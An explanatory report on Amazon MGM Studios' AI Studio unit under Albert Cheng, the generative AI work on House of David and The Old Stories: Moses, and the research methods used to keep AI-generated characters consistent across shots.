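# Amazon MGM Studios' AI Studio and its generative AI tools for film and television

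## What is Amazon MGM Studios' AI Studio, and what did it announce?

AI Studio is a small unit of Amazon MGM Studios, the part of Amazon that makes films and series, many of them for the company's streaming service, Prime Video. The unit builds software that lets filmmakers use generative AI (models that produce new pictures, video or text) in professional productions. Its head is Albert Cheng, a television executive who previously ran Prime Video in the United States. In later texts, Amazon often calls the unit AI Studios.

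Reuters made the plans public on February 4, 2026, in *Exclusive-Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026). Amazon planned to start a closed beta (a test of unfinished software by invited users only) in March and expected to have results to share by May. On May 27, Amazon MGM Studios announced that it had ordered three children's series made with AI, according to Malay Mail's *Amazon MGM backs AI-created kids’ series* (2026).

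### How a production works, and where a video model fits

Film and television productions have three stages. Pre-production is the work done before filming, such as casting, budgeting, designing sets and costumes, and drawing storyboards, which are sketches of the planned scenes in order. The second stage is filming. In post-production, editors cut the footage together, and other specialists add sound, music and visual effects and adjust the colour.

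A shot is one continuous piece of footage between two cuts. A conversation between two people in a kitchen might take a dozen shots, and viewers notice if the faces, clothes or kitchen change from one to the next. On a normal set the shots mostly match because the actors and the kitchen are really there, but keeping them consistent becomes a serious problem when a computer generates the images.

A visual effect (VFX) is an image that artists create or alter after filming, or in place of filming. For example, they might add a dragon or paint out a safety wire in a stunt. A lot of this work is tedious. To put a new background behind a moving object, an artist first has to trace the object's outline frame by frame, a process called rotoscoping. There are usually 24 frames in every second of film. Fortune (2023) described an early case of AI doing some of this tedious work, on the film *Everything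 Everywhere All at Once*. A visual effects artist used a tool from the startup Runway to cut out rocks moving through sand while dust swirled around them, which took minutes instead of days.

That tool worked on footage somebody had already shot. A video model is a generative AI model that produces new footage from text, pictures or other video. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported the release of OpenAI's Sora, which could turn a typed description into a professional-looking clip. Many video models use a method called diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to a vast number of existing images or clips and adjust the model until it is good at removing it. The finished model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's description, until a new picture or clip is left.

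Each clip starts from new random noise, so two requests for "a tired detective in a grey coat" will usually produce two different detectives. This doesn't matter in a ten-second clip for social media, but it is a serious problem in a series, where a character has to look the same from shot to shot.

### When the unit started, and who runs it

Cheng comes from the business side of television. According to *Albert Cheng*, a biography from CAPE, an organisation for Asian and Pacific Islander people in entertainment, he spent 15 years at Disney, where his teams put television episodes on iTunes in 2005 and launched the first streaming service of an American network a year later. At Amazon he was chief operating officer of the studio and co-head of television before taking over Prime Video in the United States.

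In late August 2025, Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, moved Prime Video vice president Albert Cheng into a new role working on AI. TheWrap's *Amazon Consolidates Prime Video Exec Role Into Sports and Advertising* quoted Hopkins's company-wide memo, which said Cheng would "lead content creation" alongside the studio's technology staff and help filmmakers do their most innovative work in AI. IBC, a trade publication for broadcasters, quoted another line, in which Hopkins said Cheng would lead "our investments in new tools for our creative partners". Hopkins sent the memo on a Thursday, most likely August 28, since the trade magazine Realscreen reported the news on Friday, August 29, in *Amazon Prime Video VP Albert Cheng shifts to role with AI content* (Walsh, 2025).

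Whether AI Studio itself began that day is harder to say, and the accounts differ:

- Reuters wrote in February 2026 that the studio "launched last August". The German technology site behind heise's *Amazon Prime Video* also has August.
- Forristal (2026), in *Amazon to begin testing AI tools for film and TV production*, gives "last summer", which is compatible with August.
- Cheng himself said "last fall" in an interview with the Los Angeles Times in June 2026. The interviewer, Masunaga (2026), in *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood*, wrote that the division had opened eight months earlier, which would be around October 2025.

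These probably describe two different events. The quoted parts of Hopkins's memo create a job for Cheng but do not mention a division. Evidence of a staffed division dates from the autumn. On November 10, Walsh (2025) reported four appointments to Cheng's team in *Amazon bolsters AI Studios division*, and a week later Amazon's job advertisement *Creative Executive, AI Studio* (2025) still described the unit as "newly established". It therefore seems most likely that Amazon created Cheng's role at the end of August 2025 and that the unit started work under him some time between then and October.

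All four November appointees came from elsewhere in Amazon. TheWrap's *Amazon Original Sports Content Head Matt Newman Joins AI Studios Division* named them: Matt Newman, who had commissioned sports documentaries, for live action; Ken Nakada, who had led virtual production, as a creative executive, also for live action; Jessica Fan for animation; and June Lee for business development and operations. Cheng was still in charge in October 2026, when a Hollywood trade society chose him as its chairman, as Geo News reported in *Amazon MGM chooses next chairman ahead of 80th anniversary* (2026).

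### What Reuters reported in February 2026

Interaksyon published the agency's full report, by Dawn Chmielewski and Greg Bensinger, as *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026). It is based largely on an interview with Cheng, who called AI Studio a "startup" run on the "two pizza team" principle, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rule that a team should be small enough for two pizzas to feed. Most members were product engineers and scientists, with a smaller number of creative and business people.

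Reuters gave no headcount, and the "two-pizza team" description may not have been literal. The unit had at least five named executives by then and was recruiting. The November advertisement was for creative executives "across all experience levels" in live action alone, and Broadcast International's *Albert Cheng-led division is paying up to £135,000 per year* described a hiring spree in February. An undated Amazon advertisement for a marketing manager describes the unit as "fast-growing".

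Cheng said the tools were meant to cover "the last mile" between consumer AI products and the fine control a director needs. In delivery, the phrase means the stretch from the local depot to the customer's door, and Reuters suspected a joke about Amazon's delivery business. Consumer products can make a striking clip from a one-sentence prompt, but a director may want the detective from the last shot, in the same coat, to turn his head a second later than in the previous attempt, with nothing else in the picture changed. Reuters reported that, to help close this gap, AI Studio was working on character consistency, which means keeping a character's face, body, costume and style the same from shot to shot, and on connecting AI tools to the software that film crews already use.

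The unit was relying on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for computing. Reuters wrote that it would work with several "large language model providers" to give creators a choice of tools before and after filming. Strictly, a large language model produces text, so the plan presumably also included makers of image and video models. Cheng said it was essential that the tools protect intellectual property and that other AI models not absorb what creators made with them. If an artist uploads drawings of an unreleased character and the supplier trains its next model on them, strangers may soon be able to generate that character.

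The February report gives little evidence that the tools worked. Cheng named no product and gave no test results, and Amazon did not name its production platform, Project Nara, until May. The only finished example was *House of David*, a biblical series on Prime Video. Its director, Jon Erwin, had combined AI images with live footage for battle scenes in the second season.

### The first collaborators

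Reuters also named three people from outside Amazon who were working with the unit.

| Collaborator | Background | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robert Stromberg | Director of *Maleficent*; visual effects specialist | Secret City |
| Kunal Nayyar | Actor in *The Big Bang Theory*; producer | Good Karma Productions |
| Colin Brady | Former animator at Pixar and at the effects company ILM | None named |

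It is unclear what each of them was doing. Reuters said only that AI Studio was working with the three "as it explores new tools and how best to implement them," and gave none of them a specific task or project. heise wrote that the studio was "currently testing" the tools with them, but its article draws on the Reuters report and has no other visible source for the claim, so the vaguer version is safer. The choice of people suggests that Amazon wanted to hear about where generated shots fail, which Stromberg and Brady would know from years of making images by the slow methods that AI is supposed to shorten.

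### Why Amazon wants this

The reason Cheng gave Reuters was the high cost of production, which he said makes it hard to produce more shows or take great risks. A studio with a fixed budget can afford only a few very expensive series, and will tend to pick the ones that look safe.

His second reason was time. At NATPE, a television industry conference, he pointed to *Fallout*, a large Prime Video series whose seasons take 24 months to produce. Broadcast International quoted him as saying that Amazon sees "pretty severe audience attrition" over such a gap, and that the wait is "just not economically viable". Even if AI didn't lower production costs, releasing a season a year sooner would keep some viewers who now stop watching.

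In March 2026, when the beta was due to be running, Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* reported that Amazon was already using AI to map out scenes before filming and to support effects work afterwards. "You can shoot something and see near-final visuals the same day," Cheng told Axios. The director of an effects-heavy production normally waits weeks or months for those visuals. By then the crew has long since taken down the set, so mistakes are expensive to fix. With same-day visuals, the director can reshoot while the set is still up.

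He also told Axios that Amazon could make five films for what it would typically spend on one. He gave no budget to support the figure, and it is best read as an ambition. He consistently said that Amazon would put the savings into more productions, and in June he spoke to the Los Angeles Times of taking "the same amount of money that we spend" and making more shows with it. Amazon is not obliged to do this, and if it cut the cost of each show without making more of them, it would need fewer people.

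### The promise about people

The Reuters report describes fear in Hollywood that AI will cut jobs and permanently reshape the industry. It says the actor Emily Blunt was among those alarmed by Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". It also notes that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, some of them at Prime Video, and had cited AI's successes as one reason.

Amazon said that writers, directors, actors and character designers would take part in every stage of production, using AI as a tool. Cheng said that AI could accelerate what people bring to the work but would not replace it. In later material about the unit, Amazon turned this into a set of principles. The first is that writing, design, performance, direction and cinematography are "human-driven". Another is that expertise matters more with AI than without it, because the most talented artists get the best results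 from the tools.

In March, Cheng described to Axios a "creator in the loop" model, in which people make the decisions throughout. He said Amazon needs "human inputs in all parts of the creative process" to protect its copyright. A studio that took people out of the process would risk its ownership of the finished film. Amazon therefore has a selfish motive for keeping its promise to involve them, which makes the promise easier to believe.

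The motive mainly covers senior crew, though, and a film can have human input in every part while employing far fewer people. Cheng's list for Axios was "human writers, actors, directors, heads of departments, among others", which does not name the staff who work under those heads. The November job advertisement lists uses for AI both before filming, in concept images and storyboards, and afterwards, in digital effects, compositing (the layering of separate images into one shot) and the creation of digital props and scenery. Most of the people who do that work now are neither directors nor department heads. The advertisement also mentions "final pixel delivery", the trade's term for images finished enough to go on screen, so Amazon planned to use AI for finished images as well as rough drafts for human artists to redo.

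## How did House of David use generative AI?

Prime Video was showing AI images in *House of David* several months before Amazon set up AI Studio. The biblical series, which Amazon cites as the precedent for AI Studio, follows David from his years as a shepherd towards the throne of Israel. Its creator, Jon Erwin, was already known for Christian films such as *Jesus Revolution*. He runs the series for Wonder Project, which produces it with Amazon MGM Studios. Erwin founded the company with Kelly Merryman Hoogstraten, a former YouTube and Netflix executive, to make films and television for a "faith and values" audience.

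Season 1 ran on Prime Video worldwide from February to April 2025, according to Christianity Today's *Amazon’s New Streaming Channel Has Both ‘House of David’ and ‘Sherlock’* (2025). Season 2 began on October 5 on Wonder Project's new subscription channel within Prime Video, at first only in the United States. Only six months separated the seasons, compared with 24 for *Fallout*, but AI is at most part of the reason. Director Jon Gunn said in Nerdtropolis' *Jon Gunn on Expanding the Epic World of House of David* that the crew was already shooting season 2 when season 1 aired. Erwin planned a third season to complete the story and hoped to shoot it in 2026.

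### The number of AI shots

Erwin said that 73 shots in season 1 used generative AI. The season had 850 VFX shots in total, according to *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, an Allard School of Law class-blog post about a video in which Erwin explains the work. Generative AI was therefore used in about one in twelve effects shots. The entertainment site mxdwn gave the number as 72, and later press reports round it to 70.

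The usual figure for season 2 is 350 to 400 shots made with generative AI. It comes from TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*, which summarizes an interview Erwin gave to WIRED in autumn 2025. Erwin said "upwards of 350" at the NATPE conference with Cheng in February 2026, according to Chattaway's *Newsbites*. The Los Angeles Times' *Why ‘House of David’ director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* (2026), which the Miami Herald also carried, gives the highest count, 400.

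Erwin has not given a total number of VFX shots for season 2, so the share that used AI is unknown. The shot counts also give little indication of how much of each image a model generated, because mxdwn described the 72 shots it reported as ones that "involve the use of AI". That definition covers both a real actor with a few generated soldiers on the horizon and a landscape generated entirely by a model.

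### The origin of Goliath

The best-known AI shots of season 1 are in episode 6, "Giants Awakened", which tells how Goliath, a demigod in the series, came to be. The origin sequence shows winged angels among dark mountains in the rain.

In an interview on the website of Runway, the startup whose tool had cut out the moving rocks in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Erwin said the sequence combined everything that is difficult in visual effects. Artists would normally build a three-dimensional model of each angel, down to the feathers on the wings, and then simulate the movement of the rain, smoke and wind. Erwin said building the models alone would have taken "forever".

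A video model skips most of this because it imitates the rain in its training footage instead of simulating it. Erwin thought the results were far better than those of any other VFX tool he had used. But the artist loses some control. In a simulation, the artist can turn down the wind without changing anything else, while a new request to a video model may also change the angel.

Erwin's production designer had been using AI image generators, and Erwin was impressed enough to try them himself. He started with previs (previsualisation), making rough versions of planned scenes to show the crew what he had in mind. He hadn't planned to put AI images on screen, but some were so good that he decided to raise their resolution and use them in the show.

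### How one shot came together

Nobody involved seems to have published a complete record of a single shot. Erwin and his suppliers have described enough of the stages, however, to put them in a likely order. According to mxdwn, these are the tools that he named to the trade magazine Variety for season 1:

| Tool | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Midjourney | Generates a still picture from a typed description |
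| Magnific | Enlarges a still picture and adds fine detail |
| Topaz | Enlarges and sharpens pictures and video |
| Runway, Kling | Generate video from text or from a still picture |
| Unreal Engine | Builds and displays three-dimensional scenes, originally for video games |
| Photoshop | Edits still pictures |
| Nuke, After Effects | Combine separate images into one shot |

For the Goliath sequence, the crew filmed real actors in front of green screens, the Miami Herald reported. Software can easily find and remove a flat green background, which leaves only the actor.

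To create the mountains and sky, an artist would describe them to an image generator and keep trying until one of the stills looked right. Stills take seconds to generate and are easy to replace, so it makes sense to settle the design and lighting at this stage. By season 2, the artists were also generating images from reference photographs of season 1, according to Vu Technologies (2025), a company that supplied equipment and software for the series. This helped them keep the show's existing look.

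An artist animated the still with a video model. In season 2 this was Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, which can use a still as the first frame and generate the frames that follow. Clips generated from the same still will open on the same mountain, which is unlikely when they are generated from the same sentence.

The clip then needed enlarging. In April 2026, Luma (2026), another maker of video models, was still advertising that its Ray3.14 model could produce 1080p video directly, which has only a quarter of the pixels of a 4K television. An "up-res" tool such as Topaz fills in the missing pixels with estimated detail.

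The last stage was ordinary VFX work. Artists used Nuke and After Effects to layer the filmed and generated parts together. They would normally also match the colour, focus and grain so that everything appears to come from the same camera.

The sources are less clear about how much of each figure on screen is a photographed actor. Erwin said that real actors performed the scene, according to The Movie Boards' *House of David One of the First Shows to Use AI*, a repost of promotional text. He also spoke to Runway of "photoreal digital characters". Both can be true if artists placed some actors over generated landscapes and used a model to redraw or invent other figures, but neither account explains which shots used which method.

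Erwin later compared the method to puppetry in the WIRED interview that TheWrap summarised. The director films a real actor with a real camera. That footage is the hand, and the generated world around it is the puppet. The comparison fits shots in which the actor and camera determine the movement better than shots that a model generated entirely.

He told Runway that the hard part was making the shots match, in both the characters and their surroundings.

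### Two weeks instead of five months

Erwin also told Runway that his team finished the Goliath scene in "a couple weeks" and that a traditional process would have taken four or five months. He had made the same claim to Variety when the episode was new. The figure has since appeared in several places, but Erwin is the only source for it, and Runway published it to advertise its product.

No independent measurement supports the claim. The five months are an estimate for a version of the scene that nobody made. Neither Erwin nor Runway said how many people worked on the AI version, so the claim covers only calendar time. Twenty people working for two weeks do as much work as two people working for twenty weeks, so a scene can be finished months earlier without saving any labour.

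The AI version was still probably much faster, though how much faster is unknown. The team mostly avoided the models and simulations, which would have been the slow parts of a traditional version.

### From Greece to an LED wall

The crew shot season 1 on location in Greece. For season 2, they filmed some parts in Los Angeles in front of an LED wall, the Miami Herald reported. An LED wall is a very large, bright screen that shows the background behind the actors, so the camera records both together. Its light falls on the actors' faces and armour, as natural light would outdoors, and the crew doesn't have to cut them out of a green background later. Amazon has a wall like this on Stage 15 of its Culver City lot and runs it with Unreal Engine, which lets the crew change the scenery during a performance.

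The drawback is that the scenery has to be ready before filming. On Disney's *The Mandalorian*, which made the technique famous in 2019, a virtual art department spent months building the digital landscapes. Erwin said AI lets his team create this kind of material in three or four days instead of ten weeks. If he is right, that largely explains the move. A series with a modest budget couldn't easily pay for months of digital set-building, but with generated backgrounds it can film a desert and a palace on the same stage without travelling to Greece. The wall also suited a production in a hurry, as Gunn says this one was.

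Vu Technologies supplied two LED walls, remotely controlled cameras and its own software for managing generative AI. Its chief executive, Tim Moore, said the crew could change the images live on set. He promised blockbuster results for "a fraction of the cost and time" but gave no figures.

The makers used about 30 tools, including traditional software as well as AI, to produce images, sound and video in season 2. Erwin told WIRED there were 10 to 15 "core tools" by the end, and he said he had experimented with products from Runway, Luma, Google and Adobe. The two figures are compatible if the other tools had only minor uses. No single program could do the job, so the artists had to move each shot through several companies' products. Cheng's plan to connect AI tools to the software that crews already use addresses this problem.

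Much of the new AI work went into battles. The first episode of season 2 is mostly one long battle, and Erwin wanted it to match the Bible, which he said describes 100,000 people on each side. The crew filmed the actors and then used AI to add thousands of people behind them, which took a fraction of the time conventional computer graphics would have needed, according to the Miami Herald.

### Did the AI shots replace other work?

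Erwin defends the method mainly on cost, telling WIRED that he didn't have the budget to stage some of season 2's battles and locations for real. When he first pitched the series, he was told to come up with a smaller idea. Erwin won't disclose the budget, but one of the season's directors put it at under $5 million per episode.

Erwin also argues that AI shots cost a "minuscule" amount compared with traditional VFX, which is hard to reconcile with his first argument. If Wonder Project could never have paid for the battles without AI, then AI didn't save it that money, and no VFX artist lost work. If it could have paid, then AI did save money, but VFX artists lost work. Erwin can't claim the full saving and also say that AI took no one's work. The same applies to the months he says he saved on Goliath.

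For season 1, the evidence mostly suggests that the AI shots were extra. About 777 of the 850 effects shots involved no generative AI, so conventional artists still had plenty to do. Erwin also told Variety, as mxdwn reported, that the project had been much more limited in scope before he had approval to use AI. Without AI, the episode would probably have had a shorter and plainer account of Goliath's origins. Similarly, a studio executive said in McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* that cheaper VFX don't make films cheaper, because studios spend the savings on making the films look better.

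It is harder to tell whether AI added to conventional work or replaced it in the battles of season 2. A series about a warrior king needs battles, so without AI Erwin would presumably have staged smaller ones, with more extras in costume and some conventional digital crowds. AI made the armies much bigger, but it probably also replaced some of the work that the smaller battles would have required.

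The total number of VFX shots in season 2 would help show whether AI shots replaced conventional ones or added to them. If the total was around 1,150, the number of conventional shots stayed about the same and the AI shots were additional. If the total stayed at 850 and 400 of those shots used AI, there were over 300 fewer conventional shots. Neither Wonder Project nor Amazon appears to have published the total.

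Some people in Hollywood reject Erwin's premise. The filmmaker Justine Bateman told WIRED that the industry already has more workers than jobs, and that AI solves no problem except that of a chief executive who wants wider profit margins. Erwin responds that high costs and long schedules cause the job shortage because they stop studios from approving new productions. At NATPE he called AI an "antidote to job loss" and said that *House of David* had employed 600 people. The promotional text for season 1 gives the figure as nearly 700. A series with AI shots can therefore still employ a lot of people, but these figures don't show how many *House of David* would have employed without those shots.

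He also values AI for reasons other than money. At NATPE, he described it as a more creative and collaborative way to work, and he told Runway that he felt "directly tethered" to his imagination. A director who can see a version of a scene within minutes can try a strange idea, which is hard when each attempt takes an effects team several weeks.

### Moses

Erwin used generative AI much more in *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part prequel to *House of David* with Ben Kingsley in the title role. He had the idea over Christmas 2025, wrote the script in January and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI. Amazon approved the project that month, and the first episodes came out in mid-May 2026.

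Kingsley was available only briefly, so the shoot had to be quick. Erwin told an industry conference that the team prepared in three weeks and filmed in one, without leaving the studio, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood's AI Appetite Has Sped Up*. The Miami Herald put the usual preparation time for such a project at six months, though this is an estimate. The one-week shoot is better supported than the two-week figure for Goliath, because the whole production had to fit between January and May.

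Erwin calls the method "hybrid" filmmaking. On *Moses*, editors and AI artists sat on the production floor and received the footage within minutes of filming. They added generated images and showed nearly finished sequences to Erwin and the cast, who could still redo the scene.

For the parting of the Red Sea, Erwin's team typed descriptions into models from Luma and from Kling, a Chinese company, and generated the water in less than an hour. They tried 18 versions of the sea, then showed a tidal wave on an LED wall that surrounded the set so that Kingsley had something to react to. With conventional effects, the water would have taken weeks to make, so he would most likely have been looking at a green screen.

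In other scenes, the artists used AI to add intricate carvings to the columns of Pharaoh's palace, which were cardboard boxes. The set had room for only 20 extras, so they used AI to add hundreds more. They also extended half-built sets of sand and rock. These uses come closer to replacing workers than the Goliath sequence did, because carpenters, painters and extras have traditionally done this work. When the Los Angeles Times asked about the extras, Erwin said this was the wrong comparison, because *Moses* "would have never been made otherwise". That may well be true, since the production had three weeks to prepare and its star was available for only one week.

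Erwin's limit is that AI must not replace an actor. Kingsley's performance was off limits, and Erwin said that faces are so intricate that the ones in his work are "always real". But the team did use AI to make Kingsley look younger in the scenes of Moses' youth, so the limit still allows AI to alter an actor's face.

Reports of the production's size differ widely. The Miami Herald gave a crew of 100, while TheWrap reported Erwin as saying that *Moses* employs 600 people in Los Angeles. The smaller number may include only those on set during the week of filming, and the larger one everyone who worked on the series at any point. Erwin also gave the number 600 for *House of David*, so someone may have confused the two series.

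*The Old Stories*, Religion Unplugged's review of the series, found that the show used AI aggressively to save money and criticised the execution.

### Innovative Dreams and Amazon's part

On April 16, 2026, a month before *Moses* came out, Wonder Project and Luma launched Innovative Dreams, a production services company built around the method, with Erwin as chief executive. It has a stage and a research lab in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles. The company works on Wonder Project's own titles, sells its services to other studios, and plans to train filmmakers. Since the launch, Erwin has had a direct commercial interest in persuading studios that hybrid filmmaking works.

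The company calls its process Realtime Hybrid Filmmaking. Luma described it as a mix of performance capture (recording an actor's movements to animate a digital character), virtual production and visual effects, with generative AI at every stage. In the same announcement, Erwin said he believed it was the industry's first workflow of its kind to produce finished images at scale. That claim depends on limiting the comparison to similar workflows, because the Indian company JioStar had released a whole season of a fully AI-generated series, *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, the year before, as TheWrap reported.

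Amazon's cloud division, AWS, backs Innovative Dreams, invests in Luma, and supplies both with cloud computing and AI infrastructure. AWS announced the partnership at NAB, a trade show for broadcasters, according to Broadcast (2026). Amazon MGM Studios co-produced *Moses*, which was filmed on the studio's lot in Culver City.

None of this means that Erwin used AI Studio's tools. The Goliath sequence was on Prime Video by April 2025, months before Cheng started his new job. Season 2 was already shooting by then, and when it premiered in October, AI Studio was about two months old at most. The AI products the makers name for both seasons come from outside companies such as Runway, Luma and Midjourney. Cheng nevertheless presented the series with Erwin at NATPE Global, where their panel, *AI in Action*, was billed in the programme as revealing the tools behind the series.

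*Moses* is the only one of these productions that could have used AI Studio's software, because it was shot in March 2026, when the closed beta was due to begin. There is no sign that it did. Erwin credits models from Kling and Luma for the Red Sea, and the launch announcement for Innovative Dreams mentions AWS but no AI Studio tools. At the May conference where Erwin spoke about *Moses*, Amazon presented Project Nara as a separate initiative with other filmmakers.

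## Why do AI-generated characters change between shots, and what keeps them the same?

Erwin had trouble matching shots in the Goliath sequence because of the way video models produce a clip. According to *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025), most have three main parts. A compressor shrinks the video to a much smaller grid of numbers. A denoiser, which is a large neural network, removes noise from that grid. A text encoder turns the user's description into numbers that guide the denoiser.

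To make a new clip, the computer fills the grid with random numbers. The denoiser repeatedly estimates which part is noise and removes a little of it. The compressor's other half then expands the clean grid into frames.

In the simplest design, the software engineer Sean Goedecke explains, the model treats the whole clip as one noisy input. The denoiser can use information from any frame when it works on any other, according to *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025). The detective's nose in the first frame and his nose in the last frame come out of the same calculation, so they usually match. The next shot is a separate calculation with its own noise, and the two shots share only the description unless somebody supplies more information.

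The description "a tired detective in a grey coat" fits millions of faces. *ASemConsist* (2025), a paper on still images, distinguishes between vague descriptions, which give a character many different appearances, and precise ones, which give similar appearances. A more detailed description therefore helps, but no practical description specifies a face as exactly as viewers remember it.

Reusing the same noise for every shot doesn't keep a character the same, because the next shot has a different description and often a different camera angle. Choosing the noise carefully can still help. *Keyframe-Anchored Identity Preservation for Sequential-Action Video Generation* (2026) describes a search that tries several starting noises and favours those that keep the reference face. The search requires extra short runs for every segment.

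Characters can also change within a shot. *CaT-Movie* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that even ByteDance's commercial model Seedance 2.5 stops after 30 seconds. Anything longer has to come from several runs, and a run that continues from the end of the previous one also carries over its mistakes. People in the field call these unwanted changes drift, whether they happen within a shot or between shots.

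### An illustration with 40 shots

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets the character right in 95% of shots and that each shot succeeds or fails independently. The chance of getting all 40 shots in a scene right is then 0.95^40, or about 13%. To raise that chance to 90%, the model would need to succeed in 99.7% of shots.

At 95%, an editor would find two bad shots in the scene on average and could generate those again. But somebody has to check every shot, because the chance that all 40 are right the first time is only 13%. The number of attempts also depends on more than the character's face. A clip can have the right face and still be unusable because the detective turns the wrong way or has six fingers. If only one attempt in five is usable, 40 shots need about 200 generations.

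A success rate of one attempt in five may be optimistic. For an advertisement for the gaming company Kalshi, the agency Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 it wanted to keep, according to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*. That is 20 to 27 attempts per clip, and at the same rate a 40-shot scene would take roughly 800 to 1,070. Even with that many discarded clips, the advertisement cost less than $2,000.

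Assuming that shots fail independently is also too simple. A profile view or a fight is harder than a close-up of a man sitting still, so failures will tend to cluster in the difficult shots.

### How researchers measure a changing face

Researchers usually measure how consistent a character's face is with face recognition software, which turns each face into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person should give similar lists. *Slot-ID* (2026), for example, compares a reference face with the faces in the generated frames and averages the similarity.

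Comparing faces across a cut is harder because the same person looks different from the side. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares each face with the most similar face in the other shot. Even so, videos that human raters considered fully consistent had an average raw score of only 51.5 out of 100, so the researchers adjusted the scale, raising a similarity of 0.3 to 0.6 and one of 0.6 to 0.9. The adjusted scores are useful for ranking systems, but a score of 78 doesn't mean that 78% of the faces were right.

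Researchers tested 14 systems, mostly on videos of four or eight seconds. Seedance 2.0 had the best face consistency, scoring 78.3. MiniMax H3 scored 65.3, Kling 3.0 scored 58.6, and Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro both scored 57.9. An older open model, Wan2.2, appears to do well with 74.5, but the researchers could score only about a third of its videos. It often produced one continuous shot where the script asked for several, so it had fewer cuts at which to make mistakes.

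Picture quality barely correlated with overall ranking (a rank correlation of 0.08), so a beautiful demonstration clip is poor evidence that a model can handle a scene. Kling 3.0 was better than Seedance 2.0 at cutting at the requested moment but worse at keeping faces the same, which is one reason for a platform like Project Nara to send different jobs to different models.

More seriously, similarity scores reward a video for repeating itself. If the camera never moves, every frame resembles the last. Lu and colleagues found that StoryMem, a research system that reuses its earlier frames, scored 8.4 points higher on a common similarity measure than the real films from which they had taken the test stories. Real films score lower because their directors change the camera angle.

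Lu and colleagues therefore had a multimodal language model judge, yes or no, whether a returning character was the same individual. They gave no credit if the storyboard called for a new camera position and the video kept the old one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.70 against carefully reviewed human labels, compared with 0.85 for people who labelled the videos without seeing its answers.

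### Reference images

The simplest remedy is to give the model a picture of the character. The denoiser can use the picture at every step, which determines many details that the text doesn't specify, such as the shape of the nose.

But a single picture shows a face from only one angle. When the detective turns his head, the model has to generate his profile without a reference, and the profile may differ in the next shot. *FaithfulFaces* (2026) compared a new method with ten existing ones, including the commercial products Kling and Vidu. In scenes with movement, such as a person boxing, the existing methods distorted the face to varying degrees, and some faces collapsed. The researchers who ran the comparison also developed the new method, so they had an interest in finding faults in the others, but one would expect this fault when a model works from a single picture.

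More pictures of a character help keep it the same. *Slot-ID* replaces the still with a short reference video. *Gloria* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of "anchor frames" that show the character from different sides, and it produced videos more than ten minutes long. The paper also describes two problems with references in general. The model may copy the reference instead of using it as a guide, so that the detective keeps the stiff smile from his portrait. Several references can also conflict, for instance if his hair is a little longer in one of them.

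References also cover only what someone supplied. A model that generates the detective's office may add a green desk lamp that isn't in the script. *UEC-Bench* (2026) tests whether such additions persist between shots. It allows the model to add the lamp, but once the lamp has appeared on screen, it should still be there after the cut.

### Fine-tuning on a character

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of chosen examples, such as drawings of one character. This stores the character in the model, so the artist no longer depends on one portrait.

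Retraining all of a video model's billions of parameters would be very expensive. Most people instead use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *Fine-Tuning Open Video Generators for Cinematic Scene Synthesis* (2025) applies to film scenes. The model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table W frozen and trains a small correction to it:

ΔW = ABᵀ

Here A and B are tall, narrow tables. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. If A and B are each 16 columns wide, together they contain 128,000, less than 1% as many. One modern graphics processor can then be enough to fine-tune a model with several billion parameters.

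The number of examples can also be very small. *One Image Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that starts with one picture of a person, generates more pictures from it, and adapts a video model to them in five training steps. The correction has about 0.61 billion parameters, 4% of the frozen model's size.

With so few examples, the model can easily learn the wrong thing. *T-LoRA* (2025) shows a model partway through training on photographs of a particular cat. The model's new pictures contained a flower from those photographs, but the cat was still wrong. In video, the character also has to stay the same as it moves and as the viewpoint changes, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026).

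Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had already tried fine-tuning on an animated film. Achin Jain of AWS described training an image model on frames from the short *Picchu* so that it could draw storyboards for sequels with the main character, Mayu, and her mother. A storyboard can be useful even if Mayu looks slightly wrong.

Google went further and used fine-tuned models for finished shots. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* describes an animated short about a young woman named Ada. The poof and bun in her hair must always be part of her outline and never hide her face. This rule works only in two dimensions, because a solid 3D model of the hair can't look right from every angle. After training on a few pictures of Ada, Google's video model Veo adjusted the hair smoothly as her head turned.

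When the team directed the fine-tuned model with text alone, the results looked like Ada, but her movement was "random, uncontrolled, and often bizarre".

### Pose, depth and 3D models

To control movement, an artist can give the model a second video that shows the motion without the finished look. It might show a moving stick figure, a plain 3D body, or a depth map, which records how far away everything is. The model then paints the character over this guide frame by frame. On *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, animators made rough versions of the shots in Maya, a standard 3D animation program, where they decided details such as when Ada blinked. Veo then turned these rough versions into painted images.

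A 3D guide can also help keep a body's proportions the same. *ReMoVe* (2026) uses a 3D body and a depth video from the same camera, and puts the target person's face on the body so that the guide also includes some of the person's identity. *ViPS* (2026) uses poses of a 3D character as keyframes, and the video model fills in the motion between these fixed points. The poses control the character's position but not its appearance or texture, which the model generates.

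This freedom is also the weakness, because a depth map of the detective records the position of his grey coat but not its colour. A production will therefore usually also need a reference image or a fine-tuned model.

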